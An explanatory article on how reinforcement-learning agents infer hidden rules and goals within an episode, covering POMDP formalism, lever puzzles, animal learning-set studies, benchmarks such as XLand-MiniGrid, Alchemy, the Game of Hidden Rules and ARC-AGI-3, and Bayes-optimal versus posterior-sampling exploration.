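# Hidden rules and goals in partially observed environments: how agents infer the task from experience within an episode

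## What does it mean for rules and goals to be hidden?

An environment's rules and goal are hidden when the agent is not told how the environment works or what to achieve, and has to find out by acting. Someone playing an unfamiliar video game without a manual is in this position, and so is a program taking ARC-AGI-3, the best-known current test of this ability. Researchers study this problem mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples.

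The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a neural network, a language model or an animal. At each step it receives an observation (a screen image, a line of text), takes an action, and may get a reward, a number that is higher for better outcomes. Its policy determines what it does next, given what it has observed. In a neural network, the policy depends on the weights, which are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed during a test.

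An attempt is one run of the environment from a reset to its end, such as one walk through a maze. An episode is the whole period in which the task (one particular setting of the hidden rules and goal) stays the same and the agent keeps its memory, and it may contain many attempts. This distinction hardly matters in ordinary reinforcement learning, which has a single task throughout, but it is important when tasks are hidden because the agent can use what it learns in the first attempt to do better in the second.

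### State, rules and goal

An agent may not know where things are (the state), how they work (the rules) or what counts as success (the goal). *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot doesn't know which cabinet holds the pots, which is part of the state. The appliances differ from those it trained with, so how they work is closer to a hidden rule. If the robot were not given a dinner order, the goal would be hidden too.

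In the board game Battleship, nearly everything hidden from the player is state, such as the positions of the ships. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions on a five-by-five grid. In the first, the agent observes only whether its last shot hit. In the second, it has a full record of its hits and misses, and in the third it also sees the ships. The rules and the goal are the same in all three. Exploring here means searching for ships by firing at new cells and remembering which ones have been tried.

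An agent has to discover hidden rules by experimenting. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The agent knows its chore, but it hasn't been told that it must stand in front of an object before using it, or that it can't hold two objects at once. When it breaks either rule, the game replies "Nothing happened", and language models often try the same action again. Looking more closely at the room wouldn't reveal the rule, so the agent has to change one condition at a time (walk closer, put something down) and repeat the action that failed.

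Beck and colleagues illustrate a hidden goal with a toy case in which an agent on a flat plane must reach a target somewhere on a circle around its starting point. The agent knows its exact position and how its moves work, but its observations don't show the target. It has to visit candidate places until it receives a reward, and the sensible way to do that is to walk around the circle.

The last two cases differ in where the evidence comes from. An agent can infer rules from any change that follows an action, rewarded or not, but it can infer a goal only from something that marks success. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained networks on problems where the best of several levers was unknown, then removed the previous step's reward from the inputs and left the other inputs in place. Performance fell to chance on all of these problems.

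When state, rules and goal are all hidden, a lot depends on what feedback the agent still gets. The most informative kind is a reward at many steps. In a maze from *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), the agent gets +1 at the target, loses 0.04 per time step and loses another 0.001 whenever it hits a wall. XLand-MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds with changing rules, gives a reward when the agent reaches the goal. A "level complete" signal, as in ARC-AGI-3, is less informative because it comes late and the agent must guess which of its actions mattered. An agent that sees only a changing screen can still learn the rules, but no observation can distinguish one possible goal from another, so it can only rely on prior expectations, such as that doors are for going through.

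Failures also become ambiguous. If a key doesn't open a door, the agent may have the wrong key, keys may not work on doors in this environment, or opening the door may not be part of the goal.

### The formal model

Researchers usually describe these problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A POMDP extends the simpler Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees everything relevant. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent therefore needs only a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ that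 chooses actions based on the current state.

A POMDP adds a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and a function $O(o \mid s, a)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s$. The agent receives $o_t$ and never $s_t$ itself. Two different states can look alike, so it needs the history

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, o_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, o_t)$$

and a policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ that depends on it. Many definitions leave the rewards out of the history. With a hidden goal they have to be in there, for the reason the lever experiment makes plain.

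An unknown task fits into this model through a small trick, which Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, set out in full. Let $w$ stand for the task. Chance draws it from a distribution $p(w)$ at the start of the episode. The state of the POMDP is now a pair $(x, w)$, where $x$ is the ordinary state of the environment, and it changes according to

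$$P(x', w' \mid x, w, a) = \delta(w' - w)\, P^w(x' \mid x, a).$$

The factor $\delta(w'-w)$ is zero unless $w'$ equals $w$, which is the formal way of saying that the task never changes within an episode. $P^w$ contains the hidden rules, and a matching reward function $R^w$ contains the hidden goal. The agent observes $x$ but not $w$. The best policy is the one that maximises

$$\sum_w p(w)\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, w\right],$$

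its expected total reward averaged over all the tasks that might have come up. A policy that is brilliant at one task and hopeless at the rest does badly by this measure.

Mathematically, hidden rules and goals are part of the hidden state, but it helps to distinguish them from the rest because knowledge of them stays valid for a different length of time. *Estimating Disentangled Belief about Hidden State and Hidden Task for Meta-RL* (2021) covers the case where both the state and the task are unobserved. In its setup, an episode consists of $N$ attempts of $H$ steps each. Every new attempt resets the state, while the task stays the same for all $N \times H$ steps. After a reset, what the agent has learned about a key's position may be useless, but what it has learned about how keys work still holds.

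The distribution $p(w)$ is the one part of the model that can be hard to specify. A designer can write it down for levers or random mazes, but for a game invented to resemble nothing seen before, it's much less clear what the possible tasks are, let alone their probabilities.

### Four levers and a door

An agent is in a room with a door and four identical levers, one of which opens the door. An episode consists of ten attempts, each a pull of one lever. Each time the door opens, the agent earns one point and the door closes again. The same lever works throughout the episode. When a new episode starts, the agent's memory is erased and the working lever is chosen again at random, with equal odds for all four. The goal is known here, and the hidden rule is which lever works, so $w$ has only four possible values.

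One way to handle the puzzle is to change the network's weights. Suppose lever 3 is right for thousands of pulls. Pulling it earns points, so the training algorithm makes that choice more likely, and eventually the network pulls lever 3 every time. If the right lever then changes, the network keeps pulling lever 3 until further training changes its weights enough. If the right lever changes every ten pulls, a network without memory earns only about 2.5 points out of ten, because no lever is better than another on average.

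In meta-training, the network has a memory, receives its own last action and reward as input, and trains across many episodes with different right levers. The weights can't usefully store which lever is right, but they can store the procedure of trying untested levers until the door opens and then staying with the one that worked. With its weights frozen after training, the network might pull lever 1, then lever 2, see the door open, and pull lever 2 eight more times. In the next episode it might try levers 1, 2 and 3 and stay on 3. This is in-context adaptation, because the weights are identical in both episodes and only the history differs. A perfect player averages 8.5 points this way. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two processes as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the network's internal activations.

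Memorised behaviour can be hard to spot. The frozen network that always pulls lever 3 is an obvious case, but another network might pull 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2 whatever happens. Its first pulls look exactly like intelligent search, and the difference appears only when it moves on to the next lever after the door has opened. Scores can also be misleading. If lever 3 is right in every test episode, the network that always pulls it gets ten out of ten and beats every agent that has to search for the right lever.

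### Monkeys, cards and recurrent networks

Psychologists ran a version of this experiment long before anyone ran it on neural networks. In 1949 Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which always had food under it. The monkeys could only guess on the first choice in each problem, so the second was the earliest that could show learning. According to Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, the second choice was right 52% of the time in the first eight problems and over 90% of the time in the last 112. Harlow called this the formation of a "learning set". He thought the monkeys had gained a general ability to learn problems of this type, and doubted that they still carried 344 separate habits.

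He was probably too quick to dismiss the habits. Medin lists later studies in which monkeys remembered individual pairs very well, in one case with 90% accuracy after one to seven months. Medin also doubted that a learning set needs much abstraction, and proposed that monkeys generalise the feedback from an expected reward from one problem to the next. A 1968 study in that review, by Riopelle and Moon, bears directly on the lever puzzle. Some monkeys got ten problems a day, seven of which kept recurring with the same objects correct. Their first choices on those seven soon became perfect. Having been rewarded for remembering answers to the repeated problems, though, they did worse on entirely new problems than monkeys that had seen only new ones.

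*On the historical and conceptual background of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Eling, Derckx and Maes, 2008) credits the other classic test in the field to Harlow, David Grant and their student Esther Berg. *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment* (Nyhus and Barceló, 2009) describes the standard procedure. The subject matches cards to four key cards by colour, form or number, without knowing which of these counts, and is told only whether each match is right. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. In the terms used above, this starts a new episode, but the subject still remembers evidence from the old one, which is now misleading. The characteristic mistake, called a "perseverative error", is to keep sorting by the old rule.

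Goudar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys*, ran a variant with twelve possible rules, one for each of four colours, four shapes and four patterns. Every object combines three of these features, so "correct" feedback leaves three candidate rules and "incorrect" feedback leaves nine. People needed about 6 choices to learn a new rule and trained monkeys about 28, or 21 after a correction for the stricter criterion the monkeys had to meet. A simulated player that followed one feature at a time, keeping it after a success and dropping it after a failure, needed about 13, so people evidently learn more from each answer than this strategy does. Monkeys kept following the old rule for longer than people did and paid less attention to negative feedback.

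Machine-learning research on this problem began to grow quickly in 2016, when two groups independently trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step, on whole families of reinforcement-learning tasks. Wang and colleagues recreated Harlow's experiment with photographs on a simulated screen, then tested the networks with frozen weights on images that had not appeared in training. From the second choice on, a successful network picked the rewarded image every time, whether or not its first choice had been rewarded. Only 43% of training runs reached this level, even with the better of two designs.

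They also tried a harder version of the lever puzzle, with eleven levers and five pulls. One lever gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the exact amount showed which lever was the best. Pulling it first meant accepting a lower immediate reward, 0.55 on average against 1.4 for a blind guess among the others. The trained network pulled it once, then pulled the best lever every time after that. Two standard hand-designed algorithms could not use the clue.

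Papers on this topic use "episode" and "trial" in conflicting ways. For Wang and colleagues, an "episode" is the whole stretch with one task and a "trial" is a single choice within it. Duan and colleagues use "trial" for the whole stretch and "episode" for one run up to a reset, and Beck and colleagues follow them. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) has "meta-episodes" made up of "trials". These differences can change the meaning of a sentence. "The memory resets after every episode" describes normal procedure in Wang's sense, but in Duan's sense it would mean that the agent forgets what it learned in each attempt before starting the next.

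## How are environments with hidden rules built?

Most of these environments keep the same interface, meaning what the agent can observe and which actions it can take, while the rules and the goal change. The designer stores the rules and the goal as data, which the program reads at the start of an episode. New data gives a new task, even though the screen and the controls look the same. The lever puzzle works this way, with a single number from 1 to 4 as its data.

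An agent that faces only four possible tasks needs to learn only a fixed search order. To give it more to find out, researchers either generate the data with a program or design each game by hand.

### XLand-MiniGrid

In XLand-MiniGrid, which Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) released as free software, the agent moves through rooms on a grid and rearranges coloured objects. It can step forward, turn left or right, pick up or put down an object, or operate a door, and it can carry only one object at a time. It sees only the cells around it, so some of the state is hidden along with the rules and the goal.

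A rule here is a function that changes the grid when some condition holds. The NEAR rule, for example, replaces two objects with a third when they lie on neighbouring cells. Other rules apply when the agent holds an object or stands next to one. The program checks the NEAR rule only after the agent puts something down, so carrying an object past another does not trigger it. A goal is also a function, but it only tests a condition, such as whether two objects are neighbours, without changing the grid. The program stores each rule and goal as a short list of numbers, with the type first and then the objects, so a whole task is a small block of numbers.

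Nikulin and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has one useful rule, one harmful rule and a goal:

- Useful rule: a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns into a red circle, and both original objects disappear.
- Harmful rule: putting the purple square next to the yellow circle makes the attempt unsolvable.
- Goal: a red circle next to a green circle.

The agent knows none of this, and the grid has no red circle at the start. The quickest solution is to carry the blue pyramid to the purple square, pick up the red circle that appears, and put it down beside the green circle.

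The four starting objects can form six pairs. If the task has no other rules, one of these pairs makes the red circle, one ruins the attempt and four do nothing. Suppose the agent first puts the purple square next to the yellow circle. This removes the only purple square, so the agent can't make a red circle until the next reset. The agent isn't told this and may keep searching until its time runs out. After the reset the objects are in new random places but the rules are the same, so an agent that remembers what happened will avoid that pair, while one without memory is just as likely to make the mistake again. Even an agent that makes the red circle doesn't yet know that it needs one, and still has to try putting it next to other things.

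The program that generates tasks works backwards from a randomly chosen goal. It picks rules that produce the objects in the goal, then rules that produce the inputs of those rules, and so on. The result is a tree with the goal at its root, and only the objects at the ends of the branches are on the grid at the start. The program also cuts some branches short at random, so a task can require the agent to make one of the goal's objects while the other is already on the grid.

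The program then adds distractors. Distractor objects play no part in any rule. Distractor rules use up objects that the agent needs and produce nothing useful, as in the example. Without them, an agent could succeed by pushing everything together until something worked.

Nikulin and colleagues generated four sets of a million tasks each, ranging in difficulty from "trivial" to "high", and three-million-task versions of the two hardest sets. A trivial task has a goal, no rules and three distractor objects. A task in the hardest set can have 18 rules, of which up to 14 (2 + 4 + 8) make the goal's objects and up to four are distractor rules.

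Each attempt also has a time limit, by default three times the grid's height times its width, or 507 steps on the 13-by-13 grid used in the paper's main experiments. The limit is meant to stop an agent from solving every attempt by trying everything, without remembering anything. It should work for the largest tasks. A full tree in the hardest set starts with 16 objects and a distractor, which form 136 pairs, so the agent has fewer than four steps per pair. In the example with six pairs, 507 steps are probably plenty, and the main penalty for blind search is the harmful rule.

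Nikulin and colleagues also trained an agent that received the rules and the goal as input. It still scored close to zero on at least a fifth of 1,024 new tasks of medium difficulty. A low score in this environment can therefore mean that the agent failed to plan or explore, rather than that it failed to work out the rules.

### XLand 2.0

XLand-MiniGrid is a simplified imitation of XLand 2.0, a three-dimensional world that DeepMind has not released. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes how XLand 2.0 works. The player sees the world through a first-person camera, an attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and some tasks involve two players. Each rule has a condition and a list of objects. When the condition holds, the objects named in it vanish and those on the list appear. If the list is empty, nothing replaces the vanished objects.

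XLand 2.0 shows the player the goal, whereas XLand-MiniGrid normally hides it. The designers can hide a whole rule, so that the player knows only that it exists. They can also hide just part of a rule, either one of the objects or the relation between objects that triggers it (for example, touching or being within a metre).

In one task, the player has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One rule creates the cube when two particular objects touch, and another destroys two objects when they touch. In the easier version, the player can read both rules except for the names of the objects that trigger them, so it knows that there is a useful pair and a harmful pair, and that one object belongs to both. In the harder version, the player has to discover this too.

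Bauer and colleagues estimate that the system can produce at least 10<sup>40</sup> tasks with only four shapes, three colours and at most five rules. Their generator picks a goal, builds a chain of one to four rules that leads to it, adds dead ends and up to ten distractor objects, and randomly chooses what to hide. They used these tasks to train an agent that adapts without changing its weights. They also wrote 58 tasks by hand, 30 for one player and 28 for two, to test specific abilities that people would recognise.

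### Alchemy

A player can benefit from experience with earlier tasks only if the tasks have something in common. DeepMind's Alchemy (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) makes the common part explicit. Each attempt begins with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron on a table. The stones differ in size, colour and shape, and a marker on each shows whether it is worth −3, −1, +1 or +15 points. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The player scores by dropping stones into the cauldron.

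The hidden "chemistry" determines which stone appearances can occur, what each is worth and what each potion does. Each episode has a new chemistry, drawn from 167,424 possibilities. It stays the same for all ten attempts, while the stones and potions on the table change with every attempt. The goal is almost fully visible because markers show which stones are valuable, so the player mostly has to find out how to make them.

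Some regularities hold in every chemistry:

- Stones that look the same have the same value and react in the same way, and potions of the same colour have the same effect.
- Only eight stone appearances occur in an episode. They correspond to the corners of a cube, and potions move a stone along the cube's edges.
- Each potion colour moves stones in one direction only.
- Potions come in pairs with opposite effects: red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise.
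- Some edges of the cube may be missing, so that no single potion leads from one appearance to the other, but the missing edges follow a pattern.

These regularities make each experiment more informative. Suppose the red potion turns a small stone into a large one in a simple chemistry. A player who knows how Alchemy works can conclude that red will enlarge other small stones too, unless an edge is missing, and that green will shrink large ones. A newcomer would have to test each of these effects separately. As in the lever puzzle, training can usefully store the regularities in the weights, but the agent has to infer the current chemistry from the history.

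The same chemistry can be presented through different interfaces. In the original game, the player moves a simulated hand and sees images. In a symbolic version, the agent receives a list of features and chooses a stone and a potion. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes episodes of ten attempts with 20 steps each. *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) turned the game into text for language models. If an agent does badly in all versions, problems with vision or movement can't fully explain its performance.

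### The Game of Hidden Rules

In the Game of Hidden Rules, researchers can change a single detail of a rule and measure how much harder the rule becomes to learn. The board has six rows and six columns, with a bucket at each corner. The player knows the goal, which is to clear the board by putting pieces of various shapes and colours into the buckets, but not the rule that determines which moves are allowed. After each move, the piece disappears if the rule allows the move and goes back to where it was if not.

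Pulick, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *The Game of Hidden Rules*, created a small language for writing the rules. Its basic unit lists a count, shapes, colours, positions and buckets, with an asterisk for "any". For example, `(*, [star, triangle], *, *, 0)` allows stars and triangles of any colour, anywhere on the board, into bucket 0. The count limits how many successful moves the unit permits, which makes it possible to write rules that change during play. Two lines are enough for a rule that alternates between buckets 3 and 1:

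```
(1, *, *, *, 3)
(1, *, *, *, 1)
```

After one piece has gone into bucket 3, the first line is used up and the second applies, and then the cycle starts again. A player who has just succeeded with bucket 3 will fail if they try it again, which confuses anyone who assumes that a rule links pieces to places.

The language also allows fair comparisons between rules. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Menkov et al., 2023) uses four basic rules, each of which gives a random move a one-in-four chance of being right. One rule assigns buckets by shape, another assigns them by position, and the other two require a sequence of buckets. If one rule takes longer to learn, the reason must be its logic rather than the odds of guessing correctly. About 25 people tried each rule, on three to seven boards. They passed if they made ten correct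 moves in a row, which random guessing from any given move achieves about once in a million tries.

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice. In *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a new network from scratch on each of 18 rules, using up to 10,000 boards each time. They compared two ways of presenting the board. The "feature-centric" version has eight maps, one for each colour and each shape, showing where that feature occurs on the board. The "object-centric" version lists the pieces, each with its colour, shape and position.

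Difficulty was measured by the number of moves a network made before its first run of 15 correct ones. With the feature-centric input, the median was 421 moves when each piece had to go into the nearest bucket and 12,278 when the colour determined the bucket. Filling the buckets in clockwise order took about 63,000. Removing shapes in a fixed order (square, circle, triangle, star, then again) took about 124,000, and adding a condition for missing shapes raised this to about 230,000. With the object-centric input, the colour rule took only 662 moves, while the nearest-bucket rule rose from 421 to 696. Rules about the order of colours or shapes, and rules with conditions, were the hardest with both inputs. The difficulty of learning a hidden rule therefore depends on both the rule and how the board is represented to the network.

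The study also found that networks learned a combined rule faster after training on both of its parts, and that training on unrelated rules helped least. In a follow-up, *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that earlier training could either speed up or slow down the object-centric network's learning. After training on both parts of one combined rule, the network learned that rule in about a fifth as many moves as an untrained network. For another combined rule, training on unrelated rules first made learning take more than three times as long.

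Another test placed pieces only on the white squares of a checkerboard during training, then used the whole board. In the follow-up, the feature-centric network's error rate rose from 25–35% to 55–75% for most rules and exceeded 80% for rules that depend on a piece's position. On the two rules that assign each quarter of the board to a bucket, random guessing would fail only 75% of the time, so the network had learned particular squares rather than the concept of a quarter.

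The network learned each rule through changes to its weights, not through in-context adaptation. The input would also have made adaptation difficult, because it contained the current board and the last six successful moves but no rejected ones. After a rejected move, the network therefore received the same input as before. The game itself would suit a test of adaptation within an episode if the history included rejected moves, as it does in the set-up that Pulick and Bharti's group used in 2022.

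### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3's designers built its 135 small games by hand instead of using a rule language, and tried to make each one work differently from the others. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the simple interface that all the games share. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, sometimes as a short animation. Each game draws its actions from five keys, an undo button and the selection of a cell. The game waits for the agent to act, so thinking for a long time carries no penalty in the game.

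Players get no instructions. Language models receive a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and covers how to submit an action but not what winning means. Players have to work that out from what is on the screen and when a level ends.

Players should need no prior knowledge beyond what the ARC Prize Foundation calls core knowledge. This consists of basic geometry such as symmetry and inside versus outside, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the ideas that objects persist and can collide and that some things on the screen may pursue goals of their own. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Their names are four-character codes because a descriptive title could give away the goal.

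Each game is a series of levels. The first serves as a tutorial and is easy on purpose, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. A game must have several mechanics, so a designer can't just make the same puzzle bigger. One game is therefore one task in the sense used here, and its episode runs through all the levels. (The Foundation's design rules require at least six levels, although its scoring formula assumes five.)

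To check that games are different enough, the designers ask whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. For example, if each solution takes 300 lines, the pair fails if a single program of 300 lines or fewer can solve both. This test is lenient. Any program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so if 300 lines is the shortest possible solution to either game, the pair can fail only if the second game requires no extra code. Real solutions are rarely the shortest possible, so some pairs that aren't exact copies will also fail, but two games could share half their mechanics and still pass.

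Another check limits how often a player can win by luck. Software explores each level as a network of states connected by actions, then calculates or estimates how often a player choosing at random would win. The limit is 1 in 10,000. The first level of ls20, a public game, is well above that at exactly 1 in 355, probably because the design rules allow random players to win a tutorial level occasionally.

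The Foundation set up its own game studio for this work. For each game, developers wrote a concept, built a prototype, tested it with colleagues and then gave it to ten members of the public. Only games that at least two people finished without help could qualify. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidates, and 135 games made it into the benchmark. Of these, 25 are public, and the other 110 are private so that AI developers can't train on them.

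### Generated or handmade tasks

A generator is the practical choice for training because meta-training needs many different tasks and a lot of play. XLand-MiniGrid provides both, and can run millions of steps per second on one graphics processor, while Alchemy's 3D version runs at 30 frames per second. A generator can also produce new tasks for testing with almost no extra work.

But a large number of tasks doesn't guarantee variety. XLand-MiniGrid's millions of tasks use only eleven types of rule, and eight of these are versions of two others that also specify a direction, such as "one cell above". The tasks differ mostly in which objects the rules involve and how the rules fit together. An agent that has trained on enough of them can expect objects to combine into other objects, and can start every new task by looking for the right pairs. That knowledge won't help much in a game that isn't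 about combining objects.

The tasks in an environment depend on what its generator tends to produce, as well as on what its rule language can express. Nearly all of XLand 2.0's generated tasks involve lifting objects. In one of its handwritten tasks, "Push, don't lift", two hidden rules destroy any object the player picks up, so the player has to use its body to push objects instead. The existing rule language could express this task, but a person had to come up with it.

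Handmade games bring in ideas of that kind, and the Foundation found that thinking of them was often harder than programming them. But there are too few handmade games to train agents the way XLand's were trained, and a game loses much of its value as a test once its solution has leaked.

The two approaches also differ in how well designers can define a good score. Alchemy's designers know every possible chemistry and its probability, so they could write a reference player that tracks the probability of each of the 167,424 chemistries and plans its experiments accordingly. Nobody can write such a player for ARC-AGI-3, so the benchmark compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed.

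## What would an ideal learner do?

In principle, the method behind Alchemy's reference player works for any hidden task drawn from a known distribution $p(w)$. The agent keeps a probability for each possible task and updates these probabilities after every step. It chooses each action by planning to the end of the episode, taking into account what it will learn along the way. An agent that does this without error follows the Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the highest total reward averaged over tasks drawn from $p(w)$.

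### Beliefs as part of the state

The agent's belief $b$ is a list of probabilities, one for each task, and it starts out equal to $p(w)$. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $x'$. Bayes's rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(w) = \frac{b(w)\,P^w(x', r \mid x, a)}{\sum_{v} b(v)\,P^{v}(x', r \mid x, a)}$$

Here $P^w(x', r \mid x, a)$ is the probability of that result if $w$ is the true task, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If part of the ordinary state is also hidden, the agent needs the whole history $h$ and the next observation $o$, so $P^w(o, r \mid h, a)$ replaces $P^w(x', r \mid x, a)$.

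In the lever puzzle, the learner starts with a probability of ¼ for each of the four levers. If lever 1 fails, the learner multiplies that lever's probability by 0 and the others by 1, then rescales to get 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓.

The agent never knows $w$, but it always knows $x$ and $b$. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, therefore treats the pair $(x, b)$, called a hyperstate, as the state of a new decision process in which nothing is hidden. This is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. With $k$ steps left and no discounting, the highest total reward the agent can expect is

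$$V_k(x,b) = \max_a \sum_{x',\,r} P_b(x', r \mid x, a)\,\big[\,r + V_{k-1}(x', b')\,\big], \qquad V_0 = 0,$$

where $P_b$ is the average of the $P^w$, weighted by the belief. This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning in ordinary MDPs, and the agent can solve it backwards from the last step.

In the equation, exploration counts only through $b'$, the belief that the agent takes into the remaining steps, with no separate bonus for curiosity. More information can't lower the expected value of those steps, because the agent can ignore it. It raises their value only if some possible result would change what the agent does next.

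*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) gives an example in which seeking information is a mistake. A shop can recommend any number of its products to a customer whose preferences it doesn't know. The Bayes-optimal policy shows everything every time, because the customer then picks their favourite. An algorithm with a large enough bonus for any information about the customer's tastes would show everything once, then withdraw the favourite to learn the customer's second choice, and so on down the list.

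### Four levers and a sign

Suppose the room with the four levers also has a sign that gives the number of the working lever, and reading it uses up one of the ten pulls.

As before, always pulling the same lever earns 2.5 points on average, and trying the levers in turn earns 8.5. An agent that reads the sign first earns 9 every time.

The Bellman equation gives the same answer and also covers plans that mix guessing and reading. The table shows the expected points when the agent has $k$ pulls left (at least as many as there are levers in question) and plays perfectly after its next move.

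| Levers that might still work | Pull one of them | Read the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $k$ | $k - 1$ |
| 2 | $k - 0.5$ | $k - 1$ |
| 3 | $k - 1$ | $k - 1$ |
| 4 | $k - 1.5$ | $k - 1$ |

In the last row, the first guess is right a quarter of the time and earns all $k$ points. Otherwise the agent has $k - 1$ pulls left and three levers in question, and can expect $k - 2$ points. Guessing first earns $k - 1.5$ points on average. The agent should therefore read the sign when there are four levers and guess when there are two. With three, both plans earn the same on average.

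The answer also depends on how much time is left. If the agent has only one pull, reading the sign earns nothing and guessing earns 0.25 on average. With two pulls, reading earns 1 point and guessing earns 0.75. It also matters which attempts count toward the score. Many experiments in meta-reinforcement learning give the agent a few unscored attempts at the start, and *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this changes the best behaviour. A robot chef with unscored attempts should search every drawer before cooking, while one without them should look for utensils as the water boils. In the three-lever puzzle, leaving the first pull unscored breaks the tie, because reading then earns 9 points and guessing about 8.7.

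Even the ideal learner earns one point less than the 10 earned by an agent that knows the right lever from the start. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, note that an agent that knows the task always does at least as well on average, and that the two do equally well when the learner's starting belief allows only the true task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a racing driver on a track of unknown slipperiness. The best driver loses time on the first lap or so by braking a few times to test the grip, so a poor early score can be a sign of good play.

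### Guessing a task and acting on the guess

Posterior sampling is a popular shortcut. The agent draws one task at random according to its belief, works out the best policy for that task, follows it for a while, updates its belief, and draws again. For lever problems, the method is called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper. It takes much less computation than solving the Bellman equation over beliefs, because the agent plans for only one task at a time, treating it as known.

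In the lever puzzle, the agent might draw lever 3, pull it, see it fail, and draw again from the other three. This is elimination, so it averages 8.5. The agent never reads the sign because it plans as if whichever lever it drew is certain to be the right one, which would make reading a wasted move. Reading the sign first is best only for an agent that takes its uncertainty into account.

The loss is half a point here, but it grows with the number of levers. With 20 levers and 30 pulls, elimination averages 20.5 points and reading the sign earns 29. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* has a similar example in which the clue is an action with a small payoff. The size of the payoff identifies the best action, but that action is never the best one, so Thompson sampling never takes it. Wang and colleagues gave their recurrent network an eleven-lever problem of this kind,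 and the network learned to use the clue.

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* that posterior sampling can't produce exploration that looks different from exploitation. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot chef that has to find a stove somewhere along a curved counter and returns to its starting point after each attempt. The best search is to walk along the counter and, if time runs out, resume from the same place on the next attempt. With posterior sampling, the chef instead picks one spot and walks straight to it. If the stove isn't there, it walks to another spot on the next attempt.

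Posterior sampling does well where the most promising guess is also a good experiment. Jiang, Ke and van Hasselt (2023), in *Learning How to Infer Partial MDPs for In-Context Adaptation and Exploration*, used it in a simplified Alchemy with one stone and six potions. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to estimate each potion's effect from the history. They froze its weights and had the agent draw a new guess at every step. On new chemistries, the agent came close to a player that did posterior sampling with exact probabilities. This comparison measures how well the network estimates the belief, but not how many points posterior sampling itself loses relative to an ideal learner.

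Other shortcuts put a price on information. Information-directed sampling, the method proposed in the 2014 paper, looks for the lowest ratio of

$$\frac{(\text{expected loss of reward now})^2}{\text{information gained about which action is best}}.$$

In the lever puzzle, reading the sign loses 1 point and yields 2 bits, while pulling a lever loses 0.75 points on average and yields 0.81 bits. The method picks the action with the lower ratio of squared loss to bits. That ratio is 0.5 for reading and 0.69 for pulling, so it reads the sign. With three levers the ratios are 0.63 for reading and 0.48 for pulling, so it pulls a lever. Both choices agree with the table, although the method looks only one step ahead.

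### Why the ideal is out of reach

The exact solution becomes impractical when there are many possible beliefs. The lever puzzle has only 15, one for each set of levers that might still work. If each lever instead opened the door with its own unknown probability, every pull would have eight possible results (four levers, each of which succeeds or fails), and ten pulls could produce more than a billion histories. Duff found that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

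Some of this is avoidable because the order of the results doesn't matter in this version of the puzzle. The agent could keep a tally of successes and failures for each lever, and there are only 19,448 possible tallies after ten pulls. But an environment with many states needs a tally for every combination of state, action and next state, so the number of possible tallies soon becomes too large to handle.

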